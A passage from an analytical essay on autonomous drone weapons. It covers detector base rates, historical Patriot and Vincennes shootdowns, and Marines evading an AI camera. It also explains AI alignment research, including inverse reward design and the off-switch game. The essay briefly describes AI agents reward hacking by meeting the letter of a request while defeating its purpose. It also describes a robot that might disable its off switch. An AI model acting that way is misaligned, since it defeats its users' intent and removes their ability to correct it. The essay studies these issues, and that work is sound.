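Harmless vehicles are so common that false alarms for a small percentage of them outnumber correct alarms for nearly all the hostile ones. A salesman could truthfully call this detector 95 per cent accurate, and a commander who heard only that figure might expect nearly every alarm to be right. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, call for more standardised ways of evaluating predictions. For a weapon, the most useful figure would be the percentage of alarms that are correct on a road like this one.

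Catching more of the hostile vehicles hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a detector caught all 20, only 29 per cent of its alarms would be correct. For 90 per cent to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 500 harmless vehicles.

The drones could instead take a second look at each flagged vehicle, but the mistakes in the two checks will not be independent. A farmer with failing brakes will drive as oddly on the second look as on the first. If the mistakes were independent and the error rates were the same, the second check would leave about 18 hostile vehicles and two or three harmless ones, so 88 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. It would also miss one more hostile vehicle.

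These error rates are invented, and real ones would probably be higher, since even trained soldiers disagree about what counts as hostile intent. A soldier at a checkpoint faces the same base rate, but he can shout, put a barrier across the road or fire a warning shot, and most harmless drivers will then stop. If the drones have similar options, such as flying low over the car, a detector whose alarms are right 28 per cent of the time is valuable, because the vehicles it flags are 14 times as likely to be hostile as the average. The same detector is dangerous if the drones fire a missile at every vehicle it flags without any further check. With a working radio link, an officer at headquarters could check the alarms herself, since 68 in six hours is about one every five minutes.

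### When the enemy learns the rule

The calculation also holds only if hostile drivers keep behaving as they did when the staff tested the detector. Suppose that in last month's recordings fighters usually left the main road before the bridge, perhaps to avoid a police post, and farmers seldom did. The fighters had no reason to change their route then. Once the drones start hitting vehicles that leave the road, the fighters have an excellent reason to stay on it, so using the pattern as a rule for firing removes the conditions that produced it.

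The enemy can learn the rule without stealing the software, by watching which vehicles the weapon attacks or paying a few drivers to try different routes.

If half of the 20 hostile drivers learn to drive like farmers, the detector will flag only about 5 per cent of that half. It will then catch ten hostile vehicles instead of 19, and only 17 per cent of its alarms will be correct. If frightened families also start to speed up or turn round when they hear a drone, the detector may flag twice as many harmless vehicles as before, and only 9 per cent of its alarms will be correct. The software is unchanged, but last month's excellent test results no longer show how accurate it is.

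Whole armies can also change as weapons do. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2023) grants that a swarm of AI drones might quickly defeat a modern company of soldiers, but he questions whether the company would still be the same by the time such a swarm existed. People can adapt even in a game with fixed rules. In *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) cite a human victory over a strong Go program that year. The winner used a tactic that another program had found by searching for weaknesses.

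Some behaviour is easier to fake than other behaviour. A fighter can easily switch his headlights on or drive more slowly, but it is much harder for him to make a tank light or get it over the river without going near a crossing. The staff should therefore prefer signs that the enemy can't get rid of without abandoning his purpose. This works quite well for tanks, but less well for a man who wants to plant explosives on a bridge, because he only needs to drive onto it as everybody else does.

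### Which errors better data would remove

Some of the detector's mistakes have ordinary causes, such as dust hiding a number plate, or snow when all the training recordings were made in summer. Better cameras and more recordings would reduce these errors, so they are not a fixed limit on its accuracy.

Other errors remain however good the camera is. Suppose 100 vehicles look the same to the drones' sensors and 30 of them are hostile. A rule that uses only those sensors' data cannot tell which are which. If the drones fire at them all, they hit 70 harmless vehicles, and if they hold fire, they let 30 hostile ones through. More computing power would not help. The staff need a different kind of information, such as an intercepted phone call or a villager who knows the driver.

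Even that may not be enough, because some drivers haven't made up their minds. A young man with a rifle under his seat may join the attack only if his friends do, while they wait to see what he does, so an hour beforehand none of them has a settled intention that anyone could discover. He may also decide because of something the drones do.

It is hard to tell from past failures which kind of error caused them. Hofman and colleagues argue that researchers need to better understand the theoretical limits to accuracy in complex social systems, so that people know what to expect. They sketch two explanations for why a few things succeed enormously while most do not. In one, success depends on a quality that nobody may have measured yet, and better measurement would make success predictable. In the other, success is mostly luck, and even perfect measurement would explain little. Both explanations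 produce the same spread of results. The Fragile Families contest leaves a similar doubt, since the teams may have lacked a crucial fact about each family, or the families' lives may have depended on chance.

The distinction matters less to the staff than to a scientist, because in war the staff often can't collect even the data that would help. Lindsay points out that commercial AI depends on plentiful data and many opportunities for training, while war is rare and full of confusion. The 20 hostile vehicles at the bridge would make a very small training set, even if somebody could identify them all afterwards.

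### Why better prediction needs more judgement

The forecasting contests suggest that prediction might improve. Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that better prediction would make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a vehicle is hostile. Judgement determines what matters and how much. AI makes prediction easier, but somebody still has to supply the judgement.

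Goldfarb and Lindsay argue from the economic principle that when one good becomes cheaper, people want more of the goods that go with it. Lindsay gives the example of cheap bread, which raises demand for butter and jam. Similarly, when predictions become easier to make, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that an enemy will then have more reason to attack both, for instance by feeding drones false data.

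The detector shows why a prediction doesn't make the decision by itself. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is hostile, *B* the benefit of stopping a hostile one and *H* the harm of hitting a harmless one. On a simple weighing of outcomes, firing is worthwhile only if:

> *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

*B* must be more than 2.6 times *H* when *p* is 28 per cent, but only about a seventh of *H* when *p* is 88 per cent. A better detector changes *p*, but more recordings can't determine how many farmers' lives a bridge is worth. The law also limits the commander's discretion. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, which should rule out firing at 28 per cent whatever she thinks the bridge is worth. Somebody must still judge whether the doubt that remains at 88 or 97 per cent is enough to rule out firing.

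Before detectors, a sergeant might have had to answer this question a few times in a morning. With a detector, a single threshold determines the answer for 1,000 vehicles, so a poor choice does more damage. In that sense Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that human judgement becomes more important, but it doesn't follow from their argument that a person must be watching when the drone fires. A commander who knew what she wanted could set the threshold the evening before, and her judgement would matter just as much.

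### The sceptical case

Hunter and Bowen, writing in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, are more pessimistic. They argue that command depends on abduction, which means reasoning from a puzzling observation to its best explanation. Machine learning relies on induction, which extends patterns from past cases to new ones. Hunter and Bowen hold that neither can replace the other, so more data or computing power cannot solve the problem. They apply this argument to tactical decisions as well as strategic ones.

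Suppose a lorry stops just short of the bridge, and the driver lifts the bonnet and walks quickly away. Most lorries that stop with the bonnet up have broken down, so a program that has learned this pattern will ignore this one. The sergeant on the bank wonders why a man would leave his cargo unguarded in a war zone, and he realises that the lorry might be a bomb, even if he has never seen one.

This describes what the sergeant does well, but it is a weaker argument that no machine can do it. Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow" AI. The AI forecasters of 2026 look for explanations, collect evidence for and against them and write out their reasons. Whatever logic they use internally, they handle unfamiliar questions about as well as skilled people do, so the claim that more computing power could not help now looks much too strong.

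A narrower version of the argument is still convincing. The forecasters have several minutes and the whole internet to do this, and a drone with no radio link has neither. It is also easy to produce a wrong explanation, since the driver might have gone for water. But Heller takes real soldiers as the fair comparison, and a distinction between kinds of logic doesn't show that they would guess better than a machine.

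Hunter and Bowen report a more practical doubt from Goldfarb and Lindsay, who questioned how much the AlphaDogfight trials proved, because the program had become so used to complicated opponents that a simpler threat fooled it. More practice against simple opponents might correct this fault, but only if someone notices it.

### Missiles at sea

Prediction is much easier when a weapon doesn't have to work out what anyone is thinking, as when a warship defends itself against missiles with an automatic mode like that of Aegis. Unlike a vehicle, a missile has no driver who might change his mind or turn out to be a civilian. After launch, physics limits where it can go, and few harmless things fly low and fast straight at a warship.

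The base rate of real threats is therefore much higher. Suppose 25 objects approach in this way during a battle and 20 of them are missiles. A detector with the same error rates as the one at the bridge will flag, on average, 19 missiles and 0.25 harmless objects, so about 99 per cent of its alarms will be right. Its alarms are more reliable here because there are hardly any bystanders, although the software is no better.

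The judgement is also easier. Nobody objects to destroying an incoming missile, and a shot at a decoy wastes only an interceptor, but delay could lead to the loss of the ship. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds, which leaves little time for consultation.

Even here the enemy can adapt, by sending decoys as cheap as plywood tanks or by attacking near an airliner's route. When the targets are crewed aircraft, it is again hard to tell friend from foe, as the Patriot crews found in 2003. Lindsay also recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. Its supporters argued for automation because the decisions had to be made quickly, much as a ship's captain would, but the project never got beyond research, even though its targets were simple.

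People's behaviour is harder to predict in the bridge mission than in the ship's, but easier than on an ordinary street. Tanks heading for the ramp are almost as easy to predict as missiles, because they have to come to the river. If tanks were the commander's only targets, the staff could reasonably trust the drones with much of the search. The cars and lorries are far less predictable, and a drone has to estimate where they will be when its missile lands, even if it fires only at tanks.

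## Situations the rules did not foresee

The staff cannot predict everything that will come down the road, but the drones need rules for all of it. While the staff write the rules, they picture a range of situations, often without noticing, and choose rules that work well within that range. If something else happens in the morning, the drones will apply the rules anyway. This can end badly even if the sensors measure accurately and the software follows its instructions exactly.

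### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes no rule covers what happens. Suppose enemy soldiers arrive on foot and start packing explosives under the bridge that the drones are protecting. Because the orders mention only armoured vehicles, the drones default to holding fire, and the soldiers destroy the bridge.

Sometimes a rule covers the situation but requires the wrong action. Suppose an enemy tank company changes sides at eight o'clock and drives over the bridge to join the commander. These are enemy tanks crossing before noon, so the rule requires the drones to fire.

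The categories that software uses to classify sensor data may also become outdated. Suppose tank crews have welded sheet-metal roofs over their vehicles to protect them from drones. From above, the tanks now look like sheds, and software trained on last year's images doesn't recognise them. The commander's rule about tanks is still sound, but the software won't apply it to the modified ones.

Software can easily detect a missing rule, because it can record that no rule applied and request help if the radio works. It gets no such signal with the defecting company, because every condition returns a clear answer, or with the roofed tanks, because the drones report a quiet road. A cautious default therefore helps only when a rule is missing. In the other two cases, somebody has to update the drones on the company's change of sides and supply new pictures for the roofed tanks.

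### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery applied its rules to a case they were not meant for. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's public summary of the RAF inquiry, describes the sequence of events.

The battery was in Kuwait to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. However, batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot's computer recognised these missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many different anti-radiation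 missiles available worldwide. An attack by such a missile was unlikely because no Iraqi aircraft were flying, but according to SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*, the computer had no data specific to Iraq to account for this.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, an RAF Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from a mission over Iraq. At about 18,000 feet it began to descend towards its base, and its flight profile then met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery crew's screen showed the symbol for one coming straight at them.

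The next check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent an encrypted challenge (Mode 4) and received no answer because the Tornado's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not show in the cockpit.

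Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry suggested this might have made the codes harder to obtain. The limited communications also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

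The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports its conclusion that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

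The equipment that failed that night was on the Tornado. The Patriot's computer applied its criteria as programmed, and those criteria counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy missile, which is reasonable only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. The air forces had a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. So this was mainly a case of a rule giving the wrong answer, and several precautions that might have corrected it were missing. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

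The inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between the people who plan airspace and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of IFF failure. These measures make it less likely that another Tornado crew will fly with a failed IFF without knowing it. The inquiry also criticised Patriot's criteria and rules of engagement, but those were American, and the only published recommendation about them was that British liaison officers follow up what the Americans did.

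### An order to get ready

The Americans had already changed one procedure during the war, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which apparently gave commanders a second look at each target.

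On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to each other could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the crews to prepare, but their computers were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near its target, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

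The standby rule and the officer's wish to be ready were both sensible. But the rule worked only if he took a second look before readying the launchers, and he readied them first so that he could take that look.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command. In this account, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In both accounts people acted on a false track, but they differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If interference between radars created the track, the second battery's report added little evidence, since both batteries may have been seeing the same artefact.

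In a third incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought the battery was an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody died.

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly destroyed them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whose designers had good reason to automate that task. Patriot's designers adapted the same control logic for lower airspace, where there are many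 more objects to mistake for a missile.

The Board recommended repairing Mode 4, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and sharing information better between air defence systems. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and more control for the operators. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, but no more came. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as planned.

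### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew misread the data. They reported that the plane was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

The crew of the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner that had taken off from an airfield fighters also used. The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said the captain thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received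 it. In effect, the captain was treating the aircraft as hostile until shown otherwise.

*Machine Failing* gives several explanations for the crew's mistake. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems and had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator. The crew may also have mistaken the aircraft's falling range for its altitude. Or Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number may then have belonged to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

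Asking an operator to check the computer might have saved the Tornado. On the *Vincennes*, the operators misread the display, although the people who designed it share the blame. The staff at the bridge therefore can't rely only on having a person at a screen to handle unforeseen situations. They also need to ask what he can see there and how much arithmetic he has to do to understand it.

### Marines in a cardboard box

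Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds* a case in which a sensor's category did not fit what it encountered. The system was designed to detect people and came from a DARPA programme called Squad X, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Eight US Marines spent six days helping to train it, according to Futurism. The developers then put the system in the middle of a roundabout, and the Marines tried to approach it undetected.

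Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another walked along with branches from a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight Marines. Scharre, quoted in Business Insider, explained that the AI had learned to detect humans walking but had not learned about somersaults, boxes or trees.

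This is an anecdote about one system, and it is unclear when the test took place or whether the system was later improved. A detector trained on far more varied pictures would probably do better today. But the Marines found the gaps in only a day, without any special knowledge of neural networks.

When a guard fails to detect a person, an enemy soldier may get past, but the same mistake by the drones could kill a civilian. The software might not recognise a family sheltering under a mattress beside the road as people, and the rule against firing near civilians would then not stop the shot. The staff therefore cannot assume that a system which sometimes misses people is erring on the safe side.

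### What clean tests can prove

Testing finds many of these gaps, and the staff should do as much of it as they can. But a clean record supports a smaller claim than people tend to assume. If a drone makes a serious mistake with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim a limit on *p* with 95 per cent confidence find the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

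> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 30,000 trials with no mistakes, testers can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a million observations would produce 100 mistaken engagements. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, so their failure rate per observation was probably much lower than 30,000 clean trials could have established. To claim a rate below 1 in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

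The trials must also be independent. If every run uses the same simulator and none of its tanks has a metal roof, the staff will learn nothing about roofed tanks from another 10,000 runs.

More importantly, the limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. Let *q* be the share of real situations that are unlike any of them, and *r* the failure rate in those situations. Then:

> overall failure rate = (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *r*

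If 1 per cent of situations are new and the drones get half of them wrong, the new situations alone cause a failure rate of 1 in 200, which is 50 times the limit the testers had claimed. The test record contains no information about how often new situations occur or how often the drones get them wrong.

The staff can estimate *q* roughly with a method from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If they film 1,000 vehicles on the approach road and 30 are of a kind that appears only once, then about 3 per cent of the vehicles they see next will be of kinds they haven't seen before. But this estimate assumes that the traffic stays the same, and the arrival of armed drones is likely to change it.

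Tests can also be easier than real operations in ways their designers overlook. Before the *Vincennes* shootdown, US government auditors were already examining the tests of Aegis. *Machine Failing* recounts that threats could come only from a predictable area, and that other aircraft left the test area shortly before the threats appeared. Crews could therefore work out roughly when and from where an attack would come. In the Gulf, nobody cleared other aircraft from the area beforehand.

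Engineers sometimes know about a fault but misjudge when it will matter. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. A crew at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did, and their battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

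Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose that armed forces field an AI system only after stress tests in varied conditions, including deliberate attempts to fool it. They accept that no testing gives complete confidence, and ask for documented evidence of what the system can and cannot do. With that evidence, the staff could compare the tested conditions with the weather, traffic and vehicles at the bridge, though they would still have to notice which differences matter.

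### When no rule fits

Human crews also meet unforeseen situations, and often handle them badly. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters' external fuel tanks made them look like Soviet-made Hinds with weapons pods, and their replies to electronic identification (IFF) signals were inconsistent. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's strike group had launched its first attack on Houthi targets hours earlier, and the crew said the Houthis had responded sooner than expected.

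In *Cutting the Cord* (2014), Trsek, then an Air Force lieutenant colonel, uses the Black Hawk and *Vincennes* shootdowns to argue that machines might do better than people. Like Arkin's governor, such a machine would hold fire below a set level of confidence, and it would not be biased toward its first interpretation of events. Trsek admits that nobody can prove how events would otherwise have gone.

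His argument is quite persuasive for the *Vincennes*, because the evidence was contradictory. The airliner had returned both a military and a civilian IFF code, and the data showed it climbing. The argument doesn't work for the Tornado, which met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A confidence threshold stops a weapon from firing when a target fits its category poorly, for example because the image is blurred, but it doesn't help when the category is so broad that the wrong target fits it perfectly.

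If a column of enemy tanks approached slowly with its guns pointing backwards and its hatches open, a soldier might wonder why, as the sergeant did about the abandoned lorry. He could then wait, call somebody or fire a warning shot. The drones hold fire by default when no rule applies, but a rule does apply to these tanks. The drones could react to the guns and hatches only if their designers had programmed them to, or if their training had included something similar.

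All four drones run the same software, so they would probably all make the same mistake and fire on the defecting company. Trsek concedes that one error in a machine's rules could have widespread effects. One of four soldiers might object in time, although the Patriot crews who mistook the Navy jet for a missile reinforced one another instead. Once someone finds an error, however, engineers can correct every drone with the same update, while an army has to retrain its crews one group at a time.

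A simple precaution is to write down what must be true for each rule to work, and what the drones would detect if it were not. The Patriot criteria depended on enemy aircraft being in the air to launch an anti-radiation missile, and somebody could have checked whether any were. At the bridge, the staff expect enemy armour, so the drones should signal for help, or the staff should look at the pictures, if a morning passes with no tanks and a long procession of moving sheds. The company's defection is harder to detect because its tanks look exactly as they did the day before. The drones can take the defection into account only if somebody can report it to them by radio.

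## Goals that become clear only during the operation

When the tank company changes sides, the facts change but the commander's aims stay the same. In other cases, the morning may go much as the staff expected, but the commander turns out to want something other than what they wrote down. Payne called this the problem of revealed preferences, borrowing economists' term for inferring what people want from what they choose. If a commander discovers some of her goals only by acting, nobody can program them into a drone beforehand.

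### Unstated, changed and unformed goals

Sometimes the commander had the goal all along, but nobody wrote it down. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper about AI agents that satisfy the letter of a request while defeating its purpose, treats any request as an incomplete copy of what the user has in mind. It omits unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. At the bridge, the staff may have considered blocking the approach road with wrecks and rejected the idea because the relief force needs the road at noon. If nobody recorded that, the drones could block the road and still satisfy their orders. The commander would have given a clear answer if anyone had asked the evening before.

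A commander sometimes changes her mind during an operation. For example, she may order a bridge kept intact, then decide in the third hour to give it up. Asking her the evening before would not have helped, because she would have truthfully said that she wanted the bridge.

And sometimes she has no preference until she has to choose. Suppose the enemy brings up an air-defence gun, and the drones can stop the next tank only by flying within the gun's range, where she would probably lose two of the four. She needs drones tomorrow as well, but she has never considered how many of them a tank is worth. Payne's questions about how hard a machine should fight and what resources it may use up are often of this type. If the staff had pressed her for a number, she would have given one, but it might have depended on how they asked.

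These cases are hard to tell apart, even for her. Afterwards she may sincerely insist that she would always have given up the bridge. But the cases need different remedies. Better questions can uncover an unstated goal, a changed goal requires a working radio, and an unformed goal requires somebody to make her choose early.

### How the rules changed in Afghanistan

NATO's campaign in Afghanistan is a larger example of this. Its commanders had issued directives to protect civilians since 2007, according to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, yet international forces killed 828 civilians in 2008. In May 2009, American air strikes during a long firefight in Farah province killed at least 26 more. These strikes damaged the campaign. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that the US inquiry found them lawful but recommended treating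 the avoidance of civilian casualties as a fundamental part of mission success, unless troops faced a direct or imminent threat.

General Stanley McChrystal took command that June and issued a new tactical directive in July. When he led the Joint Special Operations Command from 2004 to 2008, he had concentrated almost entirely on killing and capturing important targets (Felter and Shapiro, 2017, *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*). He now wrote that the force would not win by the number of Taliban it killed, and he restricted air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds. If Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, for example, troops could break off the fight and wait for them to come out instead of calling in aircraft (Garamone, 2009, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*).

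McChrystal wrote that he could not "prescribe the appropriate use of force for every condition", and he asked his troops to absorb his intent instead. In January 2010 a crowd in Helmand province, angry at a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, threw bricks at a line of US Marines and injured several. According to Felter and Shapiro, the rules of engagement would have justified using more force, but the Marines held back until the crowd went home. The same battalion later became one of the best at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

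How far McChrystal changed the goal is debatable, because NATO wanted to defeat the insurgency both before and after July 2009. Its commanders' belief about how to do so changed, and with it the risk to their own troops that they would accept to spare civilians. Felter and Shapiro describe some supporting evidence, a 2010 study by the force's own advisers which found that attacks on coalition troops stayed higher for fourteen weeks after the coalition killed civilians. A weapon that carried the 2008 rules would have kept striking compounds whenever the law allowed, while one with the broader goal of defeating the insurgency would have had to learn for itself how the strikes affected Afghan opinion.

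The correction then went too far in places. Troops complained that the rules were too restrictive, and when General David Petraeus took over in July 2010, he found that some subordinate commanders had added restrictions of their own. He later described this in an article with Christopher Kolenda, which appears in the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*. Commanders may normally tighten the rules they receive, but Petraeus's August 2010 directive prohibited this without his approval. He also acknowledged that senior commanders "cannot anticipate every engagement" (CENTCOM, *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force*, 2010).

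Military officials told Stars and Stripes that most of his text repeated McChrystal's. But it clarified some points that a literal reader could get wrong. For example, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*, an earlier strike on a building did not settle whether civilians might be inside. In November 2011 the next commander, General John Allen, added new defaults to the directive. Under the releasable text from ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force, troops were to presume that every Afghan was a civilian and every compound a civilian structure "until otherwise apparent".

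Petraeus and Kolenda report that between 2010 and 2012 civilian casualties caused by the force fell by 41 per cent and American losses in ground engagements fell by 22 per cent. However, Petraeus was judging his own policy, and the United Nations linked the fall in civilian deaths in 2012 partly to reduced ground fighting and fewer air strikes.

Three commanders therefore revised the same directive in under two and a half years. They could consult their officers and review casualty reports before each revision. Their subordinates knew the general's intent and could ask about it, but some still gave it the wrong weight. The bridge commander, by contrast, has six hours, and her subordinates are four drones.

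### Treating the score as evidence

If the staff cannot write the goal correctly, they could design the drones to treat the written goal as evidence of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for doing this. A designer usually writes a score with certain situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there, so the score is good evidence of what she wants in those situations but poor evidence of what she wants in others.

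The method considers many candidates for the true goal, each a set of weights *w* on features of the world, and gives each a probability:

> P(*w*, given the written score) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × *w* · φ) / Z(*w*)

Here φ describes the average behaviour that the written score produces in the training world, and *w* · φ is how good that behaviour is when measured by the candidate goal. β represents the designer's competence, and Z(*w*) corrects for how well other scores would have done. A candidate becomes more probable if a designer who wanted that goal would have had good reason to write this score.

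Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid where a robot must reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training map had no lava, so the designer forgot to penalise it, but lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. A robot that took its score literally would drive through the lava if that was the shortest way. The robot that used inverse reward design calculated that any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so its score gave no information about how to value lava. Its cautious planner therefore went round.

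The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and learned its score from raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The behaviour the method used as evidence then depended on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to infer from the raw readings what information the robot lacked. Drones that force everything they see into a few known categories would have the same difficulty.

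In the bridge example, the benefit is that if no boat passed under the span in training, the drones would not treat the lack of a penalty for sinking one as permission to do so. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot also avoids good things it has never encountered, such as a pot of gold. Cautious drones might similarly pass up a useful tactic because it led to an unfamiliar situation.

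The method also assumes that there is a definite goal to find. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, states that the designer knows the true reward implicitly. Marklund and colleagues likewise represent what the designer wants as a single function that the agent does not know. This works well when the commander has a goal but has not stated it. If she changes her mind at nine o'clock, however, the drones will still be inferring what she wanted the evening before. If she has never compared drones with tanks, she has no preference between them for the drones to infer.

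### The off-switch game

The drones could learn more by watching what the commander does during the mission. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models a person and a robot as partners in a game. The robot tries to maximise the person's reward, which it cannot observe, and treats her actions as information about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this type to analyse when a robot would let somebody switch it off.

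The robot has an action in mind and is unsure of its value to the person, *U*, which could be positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and being off is worth zero. A rational person who knows *U* will allow the action exactly when *U* is positive. Waiting then gives the robot all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. Compared with the better of its other two options, it gains:

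> the smaller of E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)

Neither quantity can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If it thinks that both good and bad outcomes are possible, it strictly gains, however confident it is that the action is good. This is the main theorem. The robot defers because her decision gives it information about *U*, so the theorem does not require a built-in preference for obedience. If the robot regarded the use of the off switch as a random event, it would have no such reason to defer.

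The result depends on several assumptions. The robot must care only about her reward and be unsure what it is. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and she might stop it by mistake. She must know the value of the action and choose accordingly. The delay itself must do no harm. She must also be the robot's only source of information, because otherwise it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide.

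Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax the assumption that the person never makes mistakes, letting her err mostly when little is at stake. The robot then weighs its own uncertainty against the person's unreliability. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

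### Should the drones drop the span?

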